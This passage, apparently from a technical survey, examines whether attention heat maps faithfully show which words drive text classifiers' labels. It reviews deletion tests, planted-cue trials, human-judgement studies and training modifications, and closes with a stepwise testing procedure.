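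A mixed version in the style of Bastings and colleagues is closer to practice. It keeps the real labels and adds a minority of texts that contain a cue. The most useful test texts have a cue that contradicts the sentiment, such as a glowing review with a cue for the negative label. If the classifier follows the cue but its heat map highlights "superb", a moderator or developer would see a puzzling mistake and no hint of its cause.

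If attention fails the trial, a faintly highlighted word in a real heat map could still be the whole reason for the label, so the heat maps shouldn't be used to rule out shortcuts. A pass is harder to interpret. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that tests with a known answer can only partly validate a method, because they can't cover every real situation. Attention that reliably finds one decisive token may do well on a hospital summary that names the disease but badly on a review whose evidence is spread over twenty words. The classifier in use is also a different network from the one in the trial, so its highlights still need their own deletion tests.

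## What human judgements of highlights can show

Deletion tests and planted cues take effort, so many papers use human judgements to evaluate highlights instead. Some compare the highlights with words that annotators marked as reasons for the label. Others ask people which of two sets of highlights explains a label better, or give people a task and measure whether highlights help. Of these methods, only tasks in which people predict or change the classifier's output can show much about what it used.

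### Words that annotators marked as reasons

Annotators read a text with its label and mark the words that justify the label. Suppose they mark only "superb" in "superb Danish thriller about a missing painter", and the heat map's two darkest words are "superb" and "thriller". The annotators marked half of the highlighted words (precision 0.5), and the heat map highlights every word they marked (recall 1), so its F1 score is 0.67.

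This calculation never uses the classifier's output. A program that coloured every word on a list of sentiment words would get a perfect score without any classifier. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore say in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that such comparisons only capture plausibility.

Highlights that agree more with annotators' choices can do worse on deletion tests. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, reports that agreement with annotators had a correlation of −0.28 with comprehensiveness and 0.57 with sufficiency. With the usual definitions, in which high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, highlights closer to the annotators' choices tended to do worse on both.

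In the same paper, evaluators rated faithfulness from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the highlights "fully capture the model's decision basis". But the evaluators saw only the text, the highlighted words and the predicted label. These don't show what the model based its decision on, so the faithfulness rating was in effect a second plausibility rating.

Eye tracking records which words people look at without asking them for reasons. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared attention weights with readers' eye movements in sentiment classification. With a window of four words, about 50% of the words overlapped in one collection of texts and about 40% in another, more than with random values. But readers also look longer at long and rare words, so some of the overlap may only mean that people spend little time on words like "of" and attention layers give them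 little weight.

### Ratings and preferences

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. The classifier has a convolutional encoder instead of a BiLSTM, and a separate set of attention weights for each code.

For each of 100 predicted codes, a physician saw a snippet chosen by each of four methods, without knowing which method had chosen each one. Each snippet was a four-word phrase with five words of context on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the presence of the code, and could mark some as highly informative.

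| Basis for choosing the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Coefficients of a logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The word-overlap method did as well as attention, even though it doesn't use the classifier. However, Mullenbach and colleagues favoured it by leaving out cases where no phrase shared a word with the description, about 12% of the total. Counting those as failures would lower its score from 48 to about 42. With one physician and 100 codes, that is still too close to attention's 46 to tell the two methods apart.

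A physician's rejection of a highlight is also weak evidence that the classifier didn't use it. In one of their examples, attention highlighted a phrase about a leaking mitral valve for a heart failure code, and the physician did not select it. But leaking valves often accompany heart failure, so a classifier could easily have learned to use that phrase. The physician was judging only whether the phrase supported the code.

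Mohankumar and colleagues asked people to choose between heat maps from an ordinary LSTM and from one trained to have dissimilar hidden states. They used 200 texts from each of four datasets, including bAbI, a set of very short stories with simple questions. Fifteen in-house annotators, all computer science graduates, saw the text, both heat maps and both predictions. Three annotators judged each text, with the majority deciding, and they could skip unclear cases. The table shows how often they preferred the modified LSTM:

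| Dataset | Better explanation overall | Highlights all the necessary words | Highlights only important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
| SNLI | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| Quora question pairs | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

These preferences are clear, and Mohankumar and colleagues rightly present them as evidence of plausibility. On Yelp, the modified LSTM's biggest advantage was in highlighting only important words. It paid punctuation little attention there, so the annotators may have been reacting largely to the absence of darkly highlighted commas. Leaving punctuation uncoloured in the display might win many of the same votes without any change to the classifier.

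People may also prefer an explanation that has little to do with a classifier's computations. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared highlights from layer-wise relevance propagation with written explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine. A language model wrote the explanations from a prompt with instructions to make its own classification of the review and give reasons based on cues people had mentioned in interviews, such as contradictions or a promotional tone. A further prompt included a request for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation".

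The 166 participants gave 996 ratings on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better). The ratings favoured the written explanations, averaging 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so participants seem to have reported the same general impression on several measures. Many participants found the highlights arbitrary, though a few valued them for speed. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess faithfulness.

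### From "people agree" to "the model used these words"

Suppose a company collects negative film reviews mostly from a website that cuts off long texts and adds "(more)". Two classifiers trained on this data both learn to rely on "(more)", and both read "dull plot and wooden acting (more)":

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "dull", "wooden" | "(more)" |
| Agreement with annotators (F1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
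| Probability of "negative", full text | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Without "dull" and "wooden" | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Without "(more)" | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Readers would prefer C's heat map, but its highlighted words have a comprehensiveness of only 0.02, compared with 0.61 for D's. Although D's heat map looks broken, it is the one that would lead a developer to the fault in the data.

C is quite possible in a BiLSTM, since the hidden states at "dull" and "wooden" can carry information about "(more)". Something like D's heat map occurred in one training run by Zhou and colleagues, where attention fell almost entirely on the articles that determined the label of a beer review. Anyone judging by eye would have called those highlights useless.

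A highlight can also look wrong even when the data has no faults. A classifier of product reviews might treat "problems" as evidence for a positive label, because satisfied customers often write "no problems".

Agreement with human judgement would still be good evidence that the highlighted words drive the label if classifiers that relied on something else rarely produced sensible highlights. The physician's ratings give little reason to expect this, since the physician rated snippets chosen without the classifier as highly as those chosen by its attention weights. In sentiment analysis, almost any method that favours adjectives will produce highlights that look sensible.

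Human judgement is more informative when people know what the model must have used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines cases where a language model copies an answer from a supplied text that conflicts with what it learned in training. Sometimes the answer was not among the five most highlighted tokens. Those highlights seem to have missed something the model used, but that conclusion comes from the design of the task, as with a planted cue.

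### Predicting and changing the output

Arora and colleagues tested whether highlights teach people how a classifier behaves. Their classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people are about 60% accurate and BERT is about 90% accurate. The choice of task matters because people can usually guess the label an accurate sentiment classifier will give a film review, with or without a heat map.

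The 173 participants first guessed the classifier's label for a review. They then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence, without changing what it said about the stay, and saw the effect of each edit immediately. They did this for 20 practice reviews with highlights and 10 test reviews without them. Hiding the highlights in the test prevented them from giving away the label. The results for BERT were:

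| Shown in practice | Correct guesses | Labels flipped in practice | Labels flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same, with a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved the guesses. In the test, only the group that had seen the list of cue words flipped clearly more labels than the group without highlights. Integrated gradients helped while people could see them, but not afterwards. People seem to have learned more from general information about which words the classifier associates with each label than from highlights on individual reviews.

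Participants followed the highlights whether or not they helped. With LIME, 67% of first word substitutions fell on the most highlighted fifth of the words, the highest figure for any method, yet LIME was no better than showing no highlights.

Successful edits are better evidence than a preference, because they depend on how the classifier responds. Failure is harder to interpret, because the highlights may have been wrong or people may have been unable to learn a general rule from 20 reviews. Arora and colleagues did not test attention weights.

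In a study by Treviso and Martins, people predicted a model's output from the explanation alone and found attention-based explanations useful. For sentiment, this is a weak test of faithfulness. Anyone shown only "dull" and "wooden" would correctly guess that classifier C's label was "negative", even though C relied on "(more)".

### Correcting the classifier's mistakes

Companies often want highlights to help a person notice when the classifier is wrong. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested whether they do with 480 people, 80 in each of six groups. Each participant read 48 comments that another 108 people had already rated, and guessed what share of the raters had called each one toxic, choosing from four ranges.

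The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model got wrong, and it was right on only 37.5% of them. In the table, "too low" is the share of all guesses that underestimated a comment's toxicity. Five of the groups are shown:

| Shown with the comment | Accuracy | Too low | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 9.8 |
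| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 9.9 |

Highlights did not improve accuracy. Highlights shown without a prediction made people underestimate toxicity more often, perhaps because readers paid less attention to the unhighlighted text. This is a serious drawback for the heat maps that Ren and colleagues recommend for content moderators, since a moderator who underestimates toxicity may leave an abusive comment online.

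Seeing the prediction slowed people down. Adding highlights saved them nearly two seconds per comment, which made them about as fast as people who saw neither.

The main highlights came from a recurrent model that first selects words and then predicts from those alone, like the two that Zhou and colleagues tested. This ties the prediction to the highlighted words more closely than a BiLSTM's attention weights do, yet the highlights helped people no more than keywords from a simple logistic regression. So highlights can fail to help people even when there is good reason to think they are faithful, and a disappointing user study doesn't show that highlights are unfaithful.

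### Uses for which plausible highlights are enough

A medical coder justifying a diagnosis code has to find the relevant passage in a summary of perhaps 2,000 words. If the highlighted passage states the diagnosis, it supports the code, even if the classifier relied on other words to predict it. Mullenbach and colleagues had this kind of decision support in mind, and their physician's ratings are the right kind of evidence for it. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) also used attention to pick out supporting text for codes, and in its human evaluation these snippets were judged better than those from a second, distilled model.

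Highlights can also speed up checking. In *HoT* (2025), language models marked the facts in a question that supported their answers, and people checked the answers about 15 seconds faster with the highlights. The paper also cites 2019 work by Ramírez and colleagues, in which good highlights reduced the time and effort people spent on classification tasks, but poor ones made them less accurate.

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and preference in the same experiment. In 960 trials, twelve people answered quiz questions using AI-written answers and the source documents. Their accuracy was 78.1% without highlights and 84.4% when one colour marked sentences that a detector flagged as unreliable. It was 87.5% when different colours distinguished contradictions from unsupported claims, and 86.9% when each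 mark also came with an explanation.

Participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, but the written explanations brought no measurable gain over colours alone, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. In a smaller follow-up, accuracy was lower when the researchers swapped the detector's labels. So even when faithfulness doesn't matter, asking people which display they like is a poor substitute for measuring how well they work with it.

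Anyone who wants to use highlights to find passages should therefore compare people's speed and accuracy when they use attention highlights, simple keyword highlights and plain text. The comparison should include texts whose decisive passage isn't highlighted, because highlights are most likely to do harm there. If keyword highlights work equally well, there is little reason to use attention weights to find passages.

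The case for plausible highlights no longer holds when someone uses them to check the classifier itself. A developer who wants to know whether the names of ethnic groups affect a hate-speech classifier's labels could look at a hundred heat maps with every insult in dark blue and wrongly conclude that the names have no effect.

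## Changing the training or replacing the attention score

A developer who needs to know which words a classifier used can either train it so that its attention weights have more influence on the label, or keep the classifier and colour the words by a different score. Changing the training often makes the output far more sensitive to the weights, but doesn't guarantee that the highlighted words matter.

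### Pushing hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making an LSTM's hidden states less alike. Their orthogonal LSTM computes the usual hidden state ĥ_t, adds up all the earlier hidden states to get m_t, and subtracts the part of ĥ_t that points along m_t:

h_t = ĥ_t − ((ĥ_t · m_t) / (m_t · m_t)) m_t

In the toy review, the hidden states at "dull" and "plot" are (−0.8, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.1). The subtraction changes the state at "plot" to (−0.02, −0.04) and shrinks its per-position score from −1.3 to almost 0, because most of that state repeated what was already in the state at "dull". A second "superb" in a review would probably lose much of its evidence in the same way.

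The other method leaves the LSTM as it is and adds a penalty during training:

loss = prediction loss + λ · conicity

The table compares both with an ordinary LSTM and a context-free network.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Conicity penalty | Orthogonal | Context-free | Conicity: ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
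| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Anemia | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 88.27 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

On IMDB, the penalty lowered accuracy by about one point and made the hidden states as spread out as random directions. On SST, neither modified LSTM beat the context-free network, so the modifications removed whatever accuracy the LSTM had gained from context.

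Both modified LSTMs did better than the unmodified one on faithfulness tests. Shuffling the attention weights changed their outputs much more, and erasing hidden states in order of attention usually flipped the label sooner. With the penalty, the correlation between attention and gradient scores rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDB and from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon.

Shuffling and erasing attention weights leave the text unchanged, so they are weak tests of whether the words drive the label. Mohankumar and colleagues came closer to testing the words by training a second network to pick a small set of them from which the classifier could still predict the label. On IMDB, the picked words made up 22% of the text and received 47% of the ordinary LSTM's attention. When the LSTM was trained with the penalty, they made up 17% of the text and received 76% of the attention. A picked word's average weight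 therefore rose from 2.18 to 4.50 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly, but on Amazon it fell from 2.14 to 1.65 times.

### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder wanted each hidden state to stay closer to the word at its own position. Their tying method adds this term to the loss:

(δ / T) · (‖h_1 − x_1‖² + … + ‖h_T − x_T‖²)

A large δ heavily penalizes a hidden state for moving away from its word vector. Another of their methods gives the BiLSTM a second task. The method hides 15% of the words at random, and the classifier has to predict each one from the hidden state at its position. They also tried attaching the word vector x_t to the hidden state.

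The table shows F1 with additive attention, averaged over five runs. The figure in brackets is the change in F1 when the learned weights in the trained classifier are replaced with uniform ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Word vector attached | Tying | Masked-word task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−2.8) | 83.7 (−1.9) | 83.5 (−7.0) | 82.8 (−5.9) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−10.0) | 88.3 (−10.2) | 87.1 (−56.2) | 87.5 (−22.8) |
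| AG News | 95.9 (−2.3) | 95.9 (−1.5) | 95.0 (−3.3) | 95.2 (−1.5) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−9.8) | 91.3 (−25.0) | 91.4 (−39.7) | 91.5 (−76.3) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−21.6) | 92.8 (−19.3) | 91.3 (−31.4) | 89.7 (−35.0) |

Attaching the word vector made little difference except on 20 Newsgroups. It keeps information about the word at each position, but the BiLSTM can still copy the label into every position. Tying limits that copying because a hidden state close to the vector for "film" can hold less information about whether the review is negative. On IMDB, the average per-position probability of the predicted label fell from 0.625 to 0.533, close to neutral.

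The drop of 56 points on IMDB still overstates how much information the weights carry. It leaves an F1 of about 31, while random guessing would score about 50 on evenly split labels. With uniform weights, the model must therefore have labelled most reviews "negative", at least in some runs. When nearly every position is close to neutral, a slight lean towards one label shared across positions can decide the label of every review.

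The effect may also not hold in larger networks. In preliminary tests with three BiLSTM layers, uniform weights lowered the tied classifier's score by only 7.6 points on IMDB.

### Sensitive weights and important words

Tutek and Šnajder argue that this fragility is good for interpretability because fewer alternative sets of weights produce the same output. That is a real improvement over classifier A, whose output was nearly the same under any weights. But consider another invented classifier, E, reading the same review:

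| Word | Per-position score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| dull | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.0 | 0.03 |
| . | −2.6 | 0.90 |

The logit is −2.35, and moving all the attention to "a" would flip the label, so E easily passes the sensitivity test. But its BiLSTM may have carried the evidence from "dull" to the full stop. If so, replacing "dull" with "superb" would change the label while the highlight stayed on the full stop.

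The conicity penalty does not prevent this, since E's hidden states can point in very different directions. Tying discourages it, but a hidden state can stay fairly close to its word vector and still shift a little in the one direction that the last layer uses. Sensitivity to the weights therefore doesn't prove that the highlighted words matter. Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof".

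### Scaling each weight by its word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, did remove words from the text. They multiplied each attention weight by a number r_t that depends only on the word, not on its context:

c = α_1 r_1 h_1 + … + α_T r_T h_T

In the simplest version, the classifier learns one number u for each word in its vocabulary, and r_t is u times the sum of the entries in the word vector x_t. A second version learns a vector for each word instead of a number, and r_t is the dot product of that vector with x_t. A third passes the scaled word vector through a small convolutional network.

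Accuracy barely fell. For a BiLSTM with additive attention, the simplest version raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.79 on SST and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.88 on IMDB and from 0.89 to 0.87 on Anemia. The next table shows how often removing the top-ranked word changed a BiLSTM's label, averaged over five datasets and two kinds of attention.

| Ranking | Ordinary | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 6.2% | 4.8% |
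| Gradient for the attention weight | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Attention weight times its gradient | 8.3% | 12.8% |

Scaling made the plain highlights worse and the combined score better. With a linear last layer, the logit's gradient with respect to α_t is r_t (θ · h_t). Multiplying it by α_t gives position t's exact contribution to the logit, apart from the constant β. A heat map of α_t alone leaves out r_t, which now also affects how much each position counts, so anyone who adopts this training has to change the display too. Even with the combined score, removing the top word left the label unchanged in 87% of texts.

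### Sparse attention

Softmax gives every word some weight. Sparsemax can give exact zeros, because it chooses the weights closest to the raw scores among all non-negative weights that sum to 1:

α = the weights that minimise ‖α − e‖²

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. For the toy review's scores of 1.2, 0, 0.4, 2.0 and 0.6, the threshold is 1.1. "Superb" gets 0.9, "dull" gets 0.1 and the other three words, including "acting", get zero. This makes a tidy heat map, but "acting" can still affect the label through the hidden state at "superb".

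Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparse attention weights point to a small set of influential words. They first measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. On IMDB, the value was 0.71 for a BiLSTM with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a 179-word review, a value of 0.71 is what would result if about 40 words had equal influence and the rest had none. So even when sparse attention selects only a few hidden states, those states still depend on many words.

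They also used sparsegen, a version of sparsemax with an adjustable parameter λ:

α = the weights that minimise ‖α − e‖² − λ‖α‖²

Here λ must be below 1, and higher values set more attention weights to zero. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as λ rose. Meister and colleagues take this as a sign that sparsity may make attention less faithful.

Part of this fall may come from the correlation measure, Kendall's τ-b, which adjusts for ties. If only five words in a 179-word review have any attention, the other 174 are tied at zero, and τ-b cannot exceed 0.24 even if those five are the most important words and in the right order. Their finding that word importance itself becomes more spread out as λ rises is also doubtful, because they report negative correlations between λ and the spread, which would mean that importance becomes more concentrated.

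Meister and colleagues also note that Treviso and Martins found that sparse attention helped on their own measure of explanation quality. The evidence does not show that sparsity makes highlights worse, but a heat map is not more trustworthy just because few words are coloured.

### Attention trained to withstand changes

Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, trained BiLSTMs to give the right label even when someone tampers with the attention scores. At each training step, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the scores and add the most harmful small change, r:

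r = ε · g / ‖g‖

The total loss is the ordinary loss plus the loss computed with scores e + r. In the toy review with ε = 1, r lowers the score of "superb" by 0.74 and raises that of "dull" by 0.64. The logit falls from 0.72 to −0.51, so the label flips. A second version computes r from the differences between the words' scores, which tends to amplify small differences.

| Training | SST: F1 | SST: correlation with gradient | IMDB: F1 | IMDB: correlation with gradient |
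|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.27 | 0.652 | 88.77 | 0.788 |
| Random changes | 81.90 | 0.531 | 89.79 | 0.628 |
| Most harmful changes | 81.72 | 0.852 | 90.00 | 0.819 |
| Changes based on score differences | 82.20 | 0.876 | 90.21 | 0.861 |

These changes improved accuracy and raised the correlation between attention and gradients, although both could still miss a word the classifier relies on. Random changes improved accuracy nearly as much but lowered the correlation, so better accuracy is not evidence of better highlights.

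In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) sought stable explanations by looking for new attention weights that meet three conditions: the output stays close to the original, the top words largely overlap with the original ones, and altering the new weights by up to a distance R barely changes the output.

The last condition conflicts with the idea that attention weights should affect the output. Hu and colleagues describe an unlimited R with no change in output as the ideal case. A classifier that achieved this would give the same output under any weights, so its highlights would not explain that output.

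A moderate R is more defensible, but with a linear last layer the conflict remains. Changing the weights by δ_t changes the logit by Σ δ_t s_t, so a shift twice as large has twice the effect. Reducing the effect of small shifts on the logit therefore reduces the effect of large ones too. The exception is a very confident classifier, whose probability is nearly flat around the current output. Small shifts hardly change that probability, but a large one can still flip the label.

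On SST, Hu and colleagues added slight noise to one word vector and measured how much a BiLSTM's attention moved. The Jensen-Shannon divergence fell from 0.027 with ordinary attention to about 0.00000002 with their method, while F1 fell only from 0.809 to 0.802. Fixed uniform weights would score a perfect 0, so a low divergence isn't evidence of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness improved from 5.18 to 5.44 on SST and from 0.47 to 1.50 on IMDB. Values above 1 can't be drops in probability, so these scores are comparable only with each other.

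### Scores that start from the words

Attention times its gradient uses the last layer, but it still scores hidden states, so in classifier A it would favour the full stop. Three common alternatives measure the effect of the input words instead. With x_t for a word vector and g_t for the gradient of the output with respect to it, they are:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | g_t · x_t |
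| Integrated gradients | (average of g_t on the way from b to x) · (x_t − b_t) |
| Direct deletion | p(x) − p(x without t) |

A plain gradient can be close to zero for an important word when the classifier is very confident. At a probability of 0.99, the slope of σ is only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at 0.5. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradients at steps between an uninformative baseline b, such as vectors of zeros, and the input x. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for x and b. The choice of baseline matters because an ordinary classifier may never have been trained on a text of zero vectors. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem in Steerling-8B by using its trained mask vector as the baseline.

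Direct deletion needs no gradients, but it requires 180 runs of the classifier for a 179-word review. Gradient times input takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

Chrysostomou and Aletras compared these scores with attention times gradient by removing words in ranked order until the label flipped. The table shows the average fraction of the text they had to remove (lower is better) for classifiers with additive attention.

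| Encoder and dataset | Direct deletion | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Attention times gradient, scaled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BiLSTM, AG News | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| BiLSTM, Anemia | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

They report that the combined score was best in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, it was the only score in the table tested on classifiers trained with scaling. The other scores also usually needed fewer word removals to change the label on scaled classifiers, so those classifiers probably change their labels more easily. The table therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a better explanation from the effect of labels that are easier to change.

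Comparisons between the other three columns are fairer. Direct deletion did worst on the BiLSTMs, even though the test itself deletes words. In a long review with redundant evidence, removing any one word has a tiny effect, so the ranking is mostly noise. On BERT, direct deletion easily beat both gradient methods, so no single replacement is best for every classifier.

### The case for each kind of score

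Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to know which words mattered should use input-based scores. These scores account for the whole computation from word vectors to output, whereas attention weights describe one step, after the BiLSTM has mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova find it odd that researchers judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Attention is not much more convenient, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

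They concede that input-based scores have problems too. Deleting words creates texts unlike those the model was trained on, some gradient methods give unintuitive results, and a list of word scores can't fully explain a nonlinear model. Still, their argument is convincing for an ordinary BiLSTM, because input-based scores are at least meant to measure how much each word affects the label.

The case for keeping attention is strongest when a classifier's hidden states don't mix words. In a context-free network with a linear last layer, deleting a word has exactly the same effect as erasing its weight, so the weights and per-position scores give the effect of every deletion without running the model again. Mohankumar and colleagues found that such a network lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on IMDB, which may be acceptable, but by 5.9 points on Amazon.

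Attention is also worth studying to learn what the attention layer does, and it can be useful to readers with other goals. For example, Bastings and Filippova cite work by Strout and colleagues in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

### Classifying from selected words

A stricter design lets one network select words and a second network classify the text from those words alone. The selector can learn from a reward such as

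R = p(correct label from the selected words) − k · (number of selected words)

where k sets the price of each word. If the design removes the unselected words completely, the second network cannot use them. This is a real guarantee, which an attention layer over a BiLSTM lacks.

But the second network might not use every selected word, and the selector might not have relied on the words it selected. The selector reads the whole text, so it could keep "film" in positive reviews and "plot" in negative ones, and the second network could learn this code. "Plot" would then be enough for a negative label, even though the selector's evidence was the discarded word "dull". Bastings and Filippova call this danger "trojans".

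The selected text may also be too long to help. The selector that Mohankumar and colleagues trained for their ordinary Diabetes classifier kept 46% of the text on average, or about 850 words of a typical summary.

The guarantee fails if masked words are not fully removed. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies each word vector by a mask value, so a masked word becomes a vector of zeros. In a transformer that averaged its outputs over all positions, the masked positions still contributed, so a fully masked text did not produce equal probabilities for the labels. The mask had to be applied a second time for the model to perform well.

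### Many heads and layers

A BiLSTM classifier usually has one attention weight per word. A transformer has several attention heads in each layer, and each head computes a weight between every pair of positions, including each position with itself. BERT's smaller version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a 100-token text produces 1.44 million weights. To make a single heat map, someone has to choose or combine heads.

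Choosing the most influential heads may not help much. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), disabling six dominant heads in a classifier lowered F1 by only 0.007 to 0.015, depending on how the researchers selected them. The remaining heads evidently provided most of the information needed for classification.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how to combine the heads instead. They remove random sets of tokens from a language model's input and measure how the probability of its original answer changes. They then fit one coefficient θ_lh for each head h in layer l, so that this score predicts the effects:

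score of a token = sum over all heads of θ_lh · (the head's attention to the token)

Once the coefficients are known, scoring a new text doesn't require removing any tokens. The scores were about as good as those from methods that remove tokens anew for every text, even where averaging the attention heads was quite inaccurate, and they took a fraction of the computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to image regions, using 1,152 heads from a single model.

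This is good evidence that attention contains useful information about word importance in large language models, but it doesn't show that the BiLSTM heat map is reliable. With only one head, the formula multiplies every weight by the same coefficient, so a positive coefficient leaves the ranking unchanged. Even with many heads, two words that receive identical attention in every head get identical scores, even if one supports the output and the other opposes it.

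Researchers have also returned to sparse attention in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes training that penalises the number of active attention connections while keeping prediction loss the same as a dense model's. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces how such a model gets from "large" to its opposite, "small". Five late attention components carried 80% of the measured effect, while the same analysis of the dense model produced a much more complicated result. This is more encouraging than the BiLSTM results, but the explanation relied on tracing the features that attention moved between positions as well as on the weights.

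### Training for faithful explanations

Some recent methods train the explanation together with the classifier. *ToxiTrace* (2026) trains a classifier to detect toxic Chinese text so that its gradients mark the toxic passages. Masking the marked passages lowered the predicted probability of toxicity, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it from 0.887 to 0.902. The marked passages therefore mattered to this classifier, although random tokens are a weak control.

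*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to written explanations. The researchers replace each word of a text with a "redacted" marker, find the word whose removal affects the model's prediction most, and train the model to name that word in its explanation. They call the training examples "pseudo-faithful" because the examples reflect only the original model's response to one kind of removal. Training also changes the model, so a word that mattered before may no longer matter afterwards. Likewise, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a model trained with importance scores to avoid known shortcuts still needs its own faithfulness tests.

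## A procedure for testing one classifier's highlights

Suppose a company already uses a BiLSTM classifier and wants to show its highlights to moderators or customers. The steps below run roughly from quickest to slowest. Each has a stopping rule, so that the company doesn't retrain a model ten times to support a claim that a ten-minute test could have ruled out. Stopping means giving up the claim that failed, but a narrower claim may still hold.

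| Step | What to do | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Write down the sentence that the highlights should support, and which classifier and texts it covers | The sentence only says where attention went, or the highlights only help people find passages |
| 2. Compare with uniform attention | Run the trained classifier with a weight of 1/T on every position | Outputs hardly change: drop any claim that the weights determine the label |
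| 3. Inspect the per-position scores | Put all the attention on one position at a time and record the output | Every position gives the same label: drop any claim that other weights would have changed it |
| 4. Retrain | Train with at least five seeds and compare the top words | The top words differ between runs: limit the claim to the classifier in use |
| 5. Remove words | Delete the top word and, separately, a matched control | Top words do no better than controls: withdraw the highlights |
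| 6. Use a second replacement | Repeat step 5 with neutral words in place of gaps | The two methods disagree: call the result inconclusive |
| 7. Run a planted-cue trial | Train the same architecture on data with a known cue | Attention misses the cue: never use pale words to rule anything out |
| 8. Report | Choose wording that fits the results | No wording fits: show no highlights |

### The claim and the weights (steps 1 to 4)

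The claim "The highlights show why the review is negative" is too vague to test. *Null importance* (2026) suggests sharpening such a claim by asking what an importance of zero would mean and whether the chosen measure tests that. An attention weight of zero means that a hidden state added nothing to the weighted sum. A leave-one-out effect of zero means that deleting only this word leaves the output unchanged, but the classifier could still have used the word in either case.

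The claim also needs a scope. It can cover one review, one classifier's behaviour on reviews of a certain kind, or any classifier trained the same way. Only the last requires step 4.

The company should define "hardly change" in step 2 numerically beforehand, such as fewer than 1% of labels flipping and a median total variation distance below 0.02. The company should also look at the learned weights first. If they are already nearly uniform, the highlights are close to arbitrary and the procedure can end. Training a new classifier with uniform weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, instead tests whether the task needs attention at all.

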